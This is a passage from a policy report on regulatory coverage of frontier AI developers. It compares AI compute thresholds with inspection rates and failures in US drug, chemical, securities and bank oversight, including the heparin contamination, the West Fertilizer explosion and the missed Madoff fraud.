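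The number of reviews also depends on which models the law covers. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations in training, the European Union's threshold for extra duties. Two had used more than 10^26, the threshold California later adopted. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. If the law instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, and that number would grow little.

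A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the regulator's work manageable, but a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor trains a bigger one. Within a few years, models able to help build a biological weapon could fall outside the rules while more companies became able to make them. The threshold should rise only as fast as society's defences improve, which may be slower than the frontier advances.

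In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. The regulator would then have far fewer targets. It could examine how a company tests all its models, secures their weights and uses them internally, but a review of general procedures might miss a fault in one model.

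A government could also expand the regulator as the industry grows, perhaps by charging each firm for its own check. The regulator could then check all forty firms, which would raise the chance that no one deploys a dangerous system from 21 percent to 82 percent. But funding alone may not be enough, because the people best able to examine frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. A regulator that hired less experienced staff to maintain its coverage would probably find fewer faults.

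## What does drug regulation show about oversight of many manufacturers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both of the jobs compared in the coverage model. Companies need its approval before they can sell most new medicines, and it reviews every application. It also inspects plants that make medicines already on the market, but it reaches about a fifth of those plants in a year.

### Reviewing every new drug

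Thalidomide is the classic case for requiring approval before sale. Companies sold this sedative in dozens of countries from 1957, often to pregnant women with morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1960 Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was incomplete. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application a few months later.

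Kelsey's early objections to thalidomide concerned thin data and reports of nerve damage. The delay gave doctors in other countries time to discover that the drug caused birth defects. Approval worked because an unconvinced reviewer could keep the drug off the market without proving it dangerous. It also worked because other countries sold the drug first and the harm was limited to places where people took it. Kelsey's caution could not have protected Americans from a harm that crossed borders. The rule also did not cover use before sale, and Merrell had already given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. Internal deployment leaves a similar gap in AI rules.

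Today the FDA must actively approve a new drug. In the year to September 2025 it approved 682 generic drugs, 108 other new drug applications and 38 biological products, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Over two years it received nearly 10,000 applications and amendments that required it to assess a manufacturing plant, and by May 2026 it had refused to approve 28 percent of them in their existing form. Concerns about a plant led to 43 percent of those refusals.

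The FDA reviews every application without visiting every plant. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts only 156 inspections in support of applications in the same year, or roughly one for every thirty submissions that needed a plant assessment. The FDA also reviewed plants' records remotely 141 times and used 69 inspections by European regulators. For most submissions, it relied on what it already knew about the plant. This saves a great deal of work but depends on the agency's records being accurate.

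Even a full review can miss a fault. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Inspecting a fifth of the plants

In September 2025 the FDA's catalogue listed 5,953 plants making human drugs for the American market, 3,375 of them in the United States and 2,578 abroad. About half of the American plants produce medical gases such as oxygen. Over the year the agency made 702 inspections in the United States and 546 abroad, not counting those for applications. That is about 21 inspections per hundred plants in each group. The share of plants inspected is a little lower if the agency visited some of them twice.

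The FDA had about 210 drug investigators in October 2025, according to a presentation by one of the drug inspectorate's managers (Sweeney, 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). That is one for every 28 plants, and their office also handles animal drugs. Only 20 of them were on the team that specialises in foreign inspections.

Inspectors found faults serious enough to warrant official action in 18 percent of inspections. If the plants not inspected that year had such faults at the same rate, about 840 of them would have had one. The true number is probably lower because the FDA tries to inspect the riskiest plants first, but even a third of that rate would mean about 280 plants. Most of these faults never kill anyone, so inspecting a fifth of the plants each year may be a reasonable compromise for drugs, but it would be far too little if each fault could cause a catastrophe.

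The FDA's coverage of foreign plants used to be much worse. In the year to September 2007, it inspected 8 percent of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that inspecting them all at that pace would take about 13 years. The GAO estimated that inspecting each foreign plant every two years would cost more than $67 million, according to PBS News Hour (2008), when the FDA had budgeted about $11 million for the task.

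Foreign inspections then increased for some years, until the pandemic stopped most of them. The FDA made three foreign inspections between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*. The table shows totals from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) for years running from October to September, including inspections for drug applications.

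| Year | Foreign inspections | Of these, in India and China | US inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 472 | 694 |
| 2020 | 374 | 185 | 376 |
| 2021 | 59 | 34 | 306 |
| 2022 | 276 | 100 | 487 |
| 2023 | 621 | 302 | 444 |

In 2021 the FDA carried out only nine inspections in India, which had nearly 600 plants supplying the United States. The share of all FDA inspections that led to serious findings rose from 13 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2021, probably because inspectors gave priority to plants already under suspicion. The number of serious findings still fell from roughly 220 to 110 because there were so few inspections. Nothing suggests that the plants had improved, but a regulator that judged its success by the number of faults it found would have concluded that they had.

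By 2023 the main obstacle was staffing rather than travel. From October 2021 to June 2024 the FDA hired 105 investigators for its main pool and lost 105, many of them because of travel, workload and pay. In June 2024, seven of the nine posts in its China office were vacant. According to the GAO, new inspectors can take two to three years to train fully, so hiring a recruit does not immediately make up for losing an experienced inspector. The FDA's capacity to inspect suffered even though, as GAO's *FDA* (2026) notes, its funding had grown since 2008.

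### Heparin and the wrong plant

Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals use in surgery and dialysis. In January 2008 American health officials began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients, and within weeks they traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which imitates heparin's effect on blood and cost about $20 a kilogram, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin.

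The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) associated the contaminated drug with at least 81 deaths. But according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), the FDA could not establish that the contamination had caused any of the deaths, because its data were limited and many patients had other serious illnesses.

In 2004, Baxter asked the FDA for permission to buy the active ingredient from a new plant in Changzhou, China, instead of one in Wisconsin. When selecting the new plant from a computer menu, an FDA employee chose "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of the correct "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". The employee had entered the correct identification numbers for the application and the SPL plant, but the software did not flag the mismatch.

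The FDA had inspected the other plant in 2002, when that plant made a diuretic and an antibiotic. An official therefore decided no new inspection was necessary, and the agency approved the switch. China's drug regulator had not inspected the SPL plant either, PharmTech reports, because it classified the company as a chemical maker.

The lack of an earlier inspection was only part of the problem. An inspection in 2004 might have found the weak control over suppliers that FDA inspectors found in February 2008. But it could not have found a contaminant that entered the supply later, and the standard purity tests did not detect that contaminant. Baxter's auditors visited the plant in September 2007, and any problems they found were resolved to their satisfaction. Five months later, FDA inspectors found faults serious enough to block imports. The subcommittee's staff concluded that either the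 auditors were not very competent or the plant had deteriorated quickly.

The detection rate for this fault was close to zero until people fell ill. The FDA published a screening method within about two months of the first reports.

The case also shows that a count of firms can mislead. Baxter and one competitor sold nearly all the heparin in the United States, but the crude material came through thousands of small workshops in Chinese villages. FDA officials considered it impractical to inspect them all and relied on the manufacturers to trace their supplies. Two of the Chinese firms that collected crude heparin from the workshops refused to give inspectors full access, and one of these kept its laboratory and records closed. The FDA still recorded both visits under its most favourable result, "no action indicated", and the coverage figures count them as inspections.

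### The compounding outbreak

In 2012, contaminated injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis. *GAO report lends support to drive to regulate drug compounding by FDA*, a 2013 article in Pharmaceutical Commerce, reports hundreds of cases and 63 deaths.

Compounding means mixing or altering a drug for a particular patient. States license pharmacies, which makes sense when a pharmacist prepares one prescription at a time, but the New England company was shipping large quantities to clinics in many states. An official of a pharmacists' association told HealthLeaders that gaps in the law had let the company hold a pharmacy licence "while behaving more like a drug manufacturer".

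The FDA's authority over compounding pharmacies was uncertain. It varied by region because two federal appeals courts had ruled differently on the law, as GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2013) explains. Inspectors sometimes had to obtain search warrants, according to Pharmacy Times. The agency also had no list of pharmacies to inspect, because they generally did not have to register with it. FDA officials gave this as one reason for not inspecting them routinely, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *GAO Recommends Congress Clarify FDA’s Authority to Oversee Drug Compounding*.

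But the FDA already knew about the New England company. It had inspected the company in 2002 and 2004 and sent it a warning letter in 2006. Because of this history, the agency's defence divided Congress. RAPS (2013), a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told angry committees that the agency had lacked clear authority and resources, while some House Republicans replied that it had all the authority it needed. The unclear law did make every step slower and easier to challenge, but since the FDA had been able to send inspectors and a warning letter, it could also have returned to check whether anything had changed.

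The coverage model assumes that a firm corrects every fault an inspector finds, so this failure fits neither half of it. Officials had checked the company and found problems, but no one made sure that it fixed them. The model's assumption is too optimistic if two regulators can each think the follow-up is the other's job.

Congress later created a category for large compounders, called outsourcing facilities, which may register with the FDA. They pay fees that help fund their inspections, according to the FDA's *FY 2025 CQA Annual Report*. Problems remain among their suppliers and those of ordinary compounding pharmacies. The FDA Group, a consultancy, quotes figures from the agency's 2024 report on plants that supply active ingredients only to compounding pharmacies. These plants made up 18 percent of ingredient makers but 72 percent of those that faced FDA action over five years, so they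 were about twelve times as likely as other ingredient makers to face action. The FDA may have been watching them more closely, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### The eye drops

The most recent of the three cases comes closest to a simple failure of coverage. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating infections with antibiotic-resistant bacteria among people who had used contaminated eye drops. Some patients lost their sight, and some died. Afterwards, the FDA inspected the Indian plant that made the drops and found that it had not followed its procedures for keeping bacteria out, among other faults.

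FDA inspectors had not visited the plant before the outbreak. The agency had not reviewed the product either, because companies can sell many over-the-counter medicines without individual approval if they keep to standard ingredients and labels. Nobody can be sure that an earlier inspection would have prevented the infections, but inspectors know how to look for poor hygiene in a sterile plant, whereas no one was testing for the heparin contaminant.

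Other plants may be entirely hidden from the FDA. *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories* (Hagstrom and Mizell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed rules to close a loophole that lets foreign factories hide raw drug materials from its oversight.

### Numbers, distance, warning and price

The recent swings in inspection coverage reflect changes in regulatory capacity more than in the number of plants. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of plants fell by 1 percent, while the number of inspections more than tripled as travel resumed. The number of producers mattered more in the heparin case, where the FDA could not realistically have visited every workshop, and in compounding, where it did not know how many firms there were.

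Distance alone is not a convincing explanation either. In 2024 the FDA inspected 34 percent of Indian plants, 28 percent of Chinese plants and 24 percent of American plants, according to RAPS. Serious faults are also not clearly more common at foreign plants. In 2025 the FDA's statisticians compared 1,309 inspections by region. Serious findings were significantly more common than average in the United States (21.6 percent), significantly less common in China (8 percent) and close to average in India (17.9 percent).

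Older figures are mixed. From 2009 to 2014, nearly three quarters of the serious faults that the FDA found were in American plants, partly because it inspected many more of them, according to Citeline's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US*. Inspections in Asia were somewhat more likely than American ones to find such faults. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the FDA has also said its foreign inspections find serious deficiencies more than twice as often as its domestic ones, but that comparison covers food and other products as well as drugs.

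These comparisons can't show which plants are better. The FDA deliberately chooses riskier plants to inspect, and its methods differ between countries. American plants usually get no warning of an inspection, while foreign plants have generally had weeks of notice and have often supplied the interpreter. A low rate of serious findings in China could mean that the plants are good or that they had time to prepare.

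The FDA is running an experiment that could separate the two. Since March 2022 it has been making both announced and unannounced inspections in India and China, with a target of about 250 of each. One group of plants gets at least eight weeks' notice, while the other gets at most 72 hours and sometimes less than an hour. The agency plans to compare the number and type of violations, and the costs. By May 2024 it had started 94 unannounced inspections in India but only 16 in China, where visas and national security laws slowed the work. The experiment was about 61 percent complete in October 2025, and its evaluation was unfinished. Without waiting for the result, the FDA made more unannounced visits in both countries in the year to September 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

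Of the four explanations, price pressure has the clearest support in the heparin case, where the substitute cost a hundredth as much as the real ingredient. Price pressure may also affect other drugs. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of American prescriptions are for generic drugs, and that experts have long worried that some suppliers sacrifice quality to keep costs low. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more drugs itself.

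Testing drugs already in pharmacies avoids the problem of advance notice, because the manufacturer can no longer fix them. After contaminated cough syrups killed children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, the FDA tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 plants for the toxic solvents responsible, and none exceeded the safety limit. Manufacturers sometimes use these solvents as cheap substitutes, so price pressure evidently does not lead to contamination in every supply chain. But testing a product reveals little about faults the test was not designed to find. For example, the tests that existed in 2007 did not detect the contaminant in heparin.

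### Faults that the FDA found and tolerated

In another group of cases, the FDA knew about violations but still allowed the drugs in, so better coverage and detection would not have helped. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang, 2025), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that over a dozen years the agency gave exemptions to at least 22 foreign factories that had broken critical manufacturing standards. After inspectors in 2022 described a "cascade of failure" at one factory, the FDA barred it from exporting to the United States but exempted more than 20 of its drugs. A former inspector told ProPublica that the FDA had let such companies grow so large that "now we can't go back".

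The FDA had faced the same dilemma over heparin in February 2008. Baxter wanted to recall almost all of its heparin, and the FDA asked it to wait until the other main supplier could make enough for American hospitals. That was probably right, since patients can also die for lack of heparin. But with only two large suppliers, the FDA had to leave a suspect drug on sale for several weeks. A regulator's power to stop a dangerous product depends on having a substitute. A government whose hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on one developer's AI model could find it just as hard to order the company to switch the model off.

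## What does chemical regulation show about oversight of many plants and substances?

U.S. chemical regulators inspect a far smaller share of plants each year than the FDA does, although an accident at a chemical plant can kill people who live nearby. The regulators also oversee tens of thousands of substances, many of which were on sale before any law required a safety review.

### Thousands of plants and a few hundred checks

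The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the main American programme for preventing chemical accidents. A plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance must send the agency a risk management plan, which describes its past accidents, the worst release it could have and its precautions. OSHA, the workplace regulator, has a parallel standard that protects workers at plants with hazardous processes. Employers must analyse what could go wrong and audit their own compliance at least every three years.

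The EPA had 11,329 plants in its database in March 2025, but OSHA has to estimate how many plants its own standard covers. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements in the Process Safety Management* (2026) estimates 8,970, excluding plants in three states that had similar rules before OSHA did. OSHA started with the 6,028 plants in the most heavily regulated category of the EPA's database. It then added 10 percent of that number for plants with reactive chemicals, 25 percent for plants with certain flammable ones, and some smaller groups such as fireworks makers. These additions make up nearly a third of the total.

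| Regulator and period | Plants | Checks | Share of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, October 2023 to June 2024, scaled up to a year | about 11,500 | about 177 inspections | 1.5% |
| EPA, year to September 2025 | 11,329 | 472 checks of all kinds | 4.2% at most |
| OSHA, year to September 2025 | 8,970 | 65 inspections that led to citations | 0.7% |

The EPA's two figures are not comparable because they count different things. The 2024 edition of the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* counted 133 inspections under the risk management programme in nine months. The current edition counts "compliance monitoring activities", some of them under other laws. According to the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), these include record reviews and requests for information. About 59 percent of such activities across all the agency's work were inspections.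 If the same share applied here, the EPA made about 280 inspections in 2025, a rate that would reach each plant once every forty years.

OSHA's figure understates coverage because it leaves out inspections that found nothing to cite and the work of states that run their own programmes. The trend is downward, however. SAFTENG's *OSHA's data on 1910.119 October 2023 through September 2024*, from a trade website, lists 87 inspections and $3.1 million in fines. SAFTENG's *OSHA Industry Profile Report* lists 65 inspections and $1.7 million in fines for the following year. Even if federal inspectors were responsible for only half of the 8,970 plants, that year's fines came to less than $400 per plant, which would hardly affect the decision of a company making Becker's calculation.

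The European Union instead sets inspection intervals by law. Its Seveso directive covers about 12,000 sites and divides them into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Authorities must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they have set other intervals after systematically appraising the hazards. If they find a serious breach, they must return within six months. The EPA also sorts plants by hazard, but its categories determine what a plant must do, not how often inspectors visit. To visit every plant in its database once every three years, the EPA would need to make about 3,800 inspections a year, about twenty times as many as it made in 2024.

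### Are accidents becoming rarer?

Plants in the EPA's programme had 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, according to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The number of plants fell by only 7 percent, so the accident rate fell from one per 84 plants to one per 142. Inspectors visit too few plants to have found many of the faults that would otherwise have caused accidents, so most of the improvement must have come from the plants' own precautions, whatever prompted them. Even at the lower rate, there are so many plants that one has an accident every four or five days.

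Accidental releases reported to the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, have been rising. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports an analysis by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which found 83 releases in 2021 and 131 in 2025. Accidents that killed or injured people rose from 60 to 89. The EPA's figures cover a different set of accidents. The Board's reporting rule dates only from 2020, and part of the rise may reflect companies learning to comply with it.

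The disagreement matters because the EPA is using its own figures to justify weaker rules. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw much of a 2024 rule, arguing that accidents were already falling and that it had no specific data showing the new requirements would prevent more of them. But plants do not have to meet most of those requirements until May 2027, so their effect could not yet have appeared in the accident record. New Jersey has had a similar requirement to consider safer technology for years, but the EPA concluded in 2022 that it could not judge the results because the relevant industries there had between zero and two accidents a year.

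The 2024 rule would require an outside audit after one accident. The EPA now proposes to require one only after two accidents in five years, or to drop the requirement. Audits account for at most $7.5 million of the roughly $240 million a year that the proposal would save industry. Most of the rest comes from companies no longer having to analyse and adopt safer technology. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of more than 750 former EPA staff and appointees, calls the proposal a harmful shift away from prevention. The EPA expected to complete the final rule in late 2026.

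Meanwhile, enforcement has focused partly on paperwork. The EPA settled more administrative cases in 2025 than in the same months of the previous administration, and the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) attributes the rise mainly to cases about drinking water and the submission of risk management plans. Pursuing missing plans can help the agency find plants it did not know about, but it does not establish whether their equipment is safe.

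### The explosion at West

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, caused a store of ammonium nitrate to explode. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) records the deaths of 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and more than 260 injuries. Several agencies had some authority over the plant.

| Agency | What it regulated there | Last inspection |
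|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Workers' safety | 1985 |
| EPA | Accidental releases of ammonia | 2006 |
| Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | Air pollution | 2006 |
| US Department of Transportation | Transport of ammonia | 2011 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Theft and sabotage of dangerous chemicals | Never |

The Department of Homeland Security had never inspected the plant because it didn't know about the ammonium nitrate there, which the company was required to report but hadn't. The company had told Texas health officials that it held up to 270 tons, far above the quantity that required a report to the department, but nobody compared the state's records with the department's. A security inspection might not have prevented the disaster, because it would have focused on thieves and bombers.

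The plant filed a risk management plan with the EPA because it stored ammonia. The plan listed no flammable chemicals, according to Daily Kos' *Rick Perry Business is Booming*. Even a fully compliant plan could have omitted the ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports that OSHA had also inadvertently left it off the list for its process-safety standard. More frequent inspections under either programme would mostly have checked the ammonia tanks, which did not explode.

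OSHA had an older rule on storing ammonium nitrate. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) quotes the Board's finding that OSHA inspected the plant in 1985 and cited it over ammonia, respiratory protection and record-keeping. The Board found no evidence that OSHA had ever cited the plant under the ammonium nitrate rule, and employees and officials knew little about the rule. *CSB* (2016), from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, quotes the Board calling the rules a "patchwork". One gap, according to *CSB blames poor chemical storage for fatal West, Texas blast*, was that companies could keep ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside wooden buildings.

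Insurance did not make up for the gaps in oversight. One insurer found exposed 440-volt wiring in 2007, but its surveys did not cover the danger from ammonium nitrate. It later dropped the company, which found another insurer. When the explosion happened, the company had only $1 million of liability cover, and the damage ran well over $100 million. The company therefore had little financial reason to prevent an accident of that size, which is consistent with Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay.

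Europe's stricter inspection schedule might not have helped at West, because Seveso's lower tier begins at 1,250 tonnes for ordinary fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, about five times what West had reported. In September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse, France, and killed 31 people. The factory was already under the Seveso rules, but they did not properly cover the reject product that exploded. The EU tightened the rules two years later. In the United States, the Board asked both agencies to strengthen their rules on ammonium nitrate, but OSHA still described reactive chemicals as outside the EPA's programme in its January 2026 statement.

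### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA authority over most industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began making a new chemical, and could go ahead unless the agency intervened. But about 62,000 chemicals already in use went onto the EPA's first inventory without a safety review.

The agency then struggled to catch up. To order tests on an old chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it, which was difficult without test results. By 2005, according to the GAO, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted only five. Asbestos was one of the five, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the asbestos ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome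 way to control the risk.

Starting late had made the job harder as well as larger, because manufacturers and their customers had come to depend on the old chemicals and could point to the cost of replacing each one. The law also favoured old chemicals over new ones that might have been safer, because only the new ones faced a review. That review was not very demanding, since only about 15 percent of companies' notices included any health or safety test data.

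Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. Congress also required the agency, from the end of 2019, to have at least 20 high-priority existing chemicals under evaluation at any time. The agency has about three years for each evaluation, and more time to write any restrictions.

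About 40,000 chemicals on the inventory are still in use. Evaluating all of them at a rate of 20 every three years would take about 6,000 years. Most of them probably do not need a full evaluation, but the agency has to choose the ones that do, often with little data. In March 2024, almost half a century after the original Act, it issued a new ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos the United States still imported.

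The European Union made companies do most of the work on its own backlog, which stood at about 100,000 existing substances when its REACH regulation came into force in 2007. Under the principle of "no data, no market", anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Companies had to register substances already on sale by deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the highest-volume substances and some of the most hazardous. By the last deadline, they had registered more than 20,000.

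This produced far more information than the American law had, but a company can register and sell its substance once the agency has confirmed that its file is complete, without the agency judging whether the data are adequate. The law originally required the agency to examine the content of only 5 percent of files. After complaints about the files' quality, the EU raised the target to 20 percent. By the end of 2023, the agency had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 percent of those that required full data.

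In 2018, those checks found that important safety information was missing in 211 of 286 cases. The agency chose files it suspected were poor, so the share among all files was probably lower. Companies can usually keep selling a substance while they produce the missing data, so in practice the rule requires them to have a file but not a complete one.

A government that began to license AI models would have to decide what to do about those already in use. It could copy REACH and give companies a deadline to supply evidence for models they still control, but this would do little about weights already published.

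### More inspections or better ones?

Between 2007 and 2011, OSHA tried to improve its inspections of oil refineries by using a fixed list of questions together with others that changed. It ran a similar programme for chemical plants. Inspections averaged 11.2 citations at refineries and 8.4 at chemical plants, more than OSHA's earlier process-safety inspections (Chemical Safety Board, 2012). The process-safety inspections of 2025 that led to citations averaged about four each. The better questions probably helped, but refineries are also unusually complicated, and citation counts do not show whether accidents became rarer.

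Experiments give firmer evidence. For some years, California's workplace regulator chose some inspections at random within hazardous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect how dangerous the workplaces already were. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

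Adding checks therefore works when inspectors can recognise hazards and make employers correct them. A reduction of about a tenth would be far too small if the aim were to prevent catastrophes, but many workplace injuries come from momentary mistakes that no inspector could have found in advance.

More inspections did little to reduce pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator inspected a randomly chosen half of them more often, at least to the minimum its own rules prescribed. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and also more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But their average pollution did not fall significantly, and only slightly more of them met the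 limits.

The regulator reserved costly penalties, such as closing a plant, mainly for plants with extreme pollution, and the extra inspections did not find more of them. Officials had already been using local knowledge to choose which plants to inspect, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random ones. Most of the plants that received extra visits could expect little more than a warning letter, so, as at the New England Compounding Center, finding faults did not ensure that anyone fixed them.

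In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the same four economists also tested whether better checks would help. Gujarat required many plants to have an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. If every plant they reported really was over the limit, the auditors caught about 12 percent of the plants that were. With such auditors, the chance that nothing escapes in the earlier ten-firm example would be 64 percent, compared with 95 percent with good checks and 60 percent with none.

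The experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so that an auditor no longer risked losing a client by reporting bad news. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Under this arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits.

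The plants then reduced their pollution. The worst polluters made the largest reductions, and they had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator did punish extreme violations. The experiment cannot separate the effects of assigning auditors randomly, paying them centrally and repeating their measurements, so a government that adopted only one of these changes might get a smaller improvement. Outside audits of AI companies could also be unreliable if the companies choose and pay their auditors. So could the EPA's proposed audits after accidents, since the plant would hire the auditor, although the 2024 rule requires the auditor to be independent.

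## What does financial regulation show about oversight of many firms?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees more than 16,300 investment advisers, firms that manage other people's money or advise them how to invest it. It examined 13 percent of them in the year to September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), which takes its figures from the agency's latest budget request. Each year the SEC examines a larger share of its advisers than the EPA does of its chemical plants, but a smaller share than the FDA does of drug plants.

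| Year to September | Examination staff | Advisers examined |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,135 | 14% |
| 2025 | 1,066 | 13% |
| 2026 | 942 (budgeted) | 9% (estimate) |
| 2027 | 952 (requested) | 11% (estimate) |

Coverage fell when the SEC lost staff, and the growing number of advisers was not the main reason. Gensler (2024), who then chaired the agency, told Congress that advisers had increased from 12,000 at the end of 2016 to more than 15,400. Yet the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) shows that coverage stayed at 15 or 16 percent from 2019 to 2023, so the agency was keeping up with the growth. Then, in the year to September 2025, the examinations division lost 14 percent of its employees, according to the GAO.

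If examinations per employee stayed at their 2024 level, coverage would fall from 14 percent to about 11 percent in 2026, mostly because of lost staff rather than new advisers. The SEC expected a steeper fall and did not explain why. Lost experience may have contributed. GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees from several divisions for *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), and 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or expertise with them.

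If the SEC chose advisers at random, examining 15 percent a year, the old rate, would leave about 20 percent of them unexamined after ten years, and examining 9 percent a year would leave 39 percent. In practice it concentrates on the firms it considers riskiest. It examines only some advisers each year, but in 2024 it examined every "systemically important" market utility in its programme. These organisations, such as clearing houses, complete trades for the whole market, so the failure of one could spread through the financial system.

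### Five chances to catch Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, used some investors' money to pay others who wanted theirs back. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. The SEC had examined his firm three times and investigated it twice over 16 years in response to a series of detailed complaints, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009).

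A simple check would have exposed Madoff. He claimed to be trading large quantities of shares, and a central depository keeps records of who holds American shares. Staff could have asked the depository whether his firm held what he said it did. Instead, they relied largely on documents he supplied, and when they caught him in contradictions, they accepted his explanations. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository and assumed they would discover the fraud within days, but they never followed it up properly.

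The inspector general found no evidence that Madoff had improper connections with the staff who examined him, according to beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's*. The inquiries failed because of poor skill and methods. If each of the five had had an independent 50 percent chance of uncovering the fraud, all five would have missed it only about 3 percent of the time. But they shared the same weakness, so the later ones added little. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results could repeat the mistake in every check.

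### When the supervisors left

Bank supervisors follow a bank over time, judge the quality of its loans and managers, and press it to correct problems. Economists have studied what happens when banks get more or less of this supervision, and the clearest evidence comes from an office move.

In the early 1980s, regional offices supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent them to home buyers. In September 1983, the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them. Supervision took about two years to recover.

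*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment. It compared federally chartered savings institutions in the district with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move. All were subject to the same federal rules, so a difference that appeared after the move probably came from weaker supervision.

The institutions that lost their supervisors took more risks. The share of their assets in riskier property investments, such as loans to developers, rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at other institutions, on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, seemed to improve slightly, but only because they used accounting devices more. Without these, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point, when many institutions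 had little more than that to spare.

In early 1986 the national regulator sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts to Dallas for six weeks. They did more than three times as many examinations as local staff had done in all of 1985. Their findings led to more than 500 criminal referrals, and the growth in risky lending stopped.

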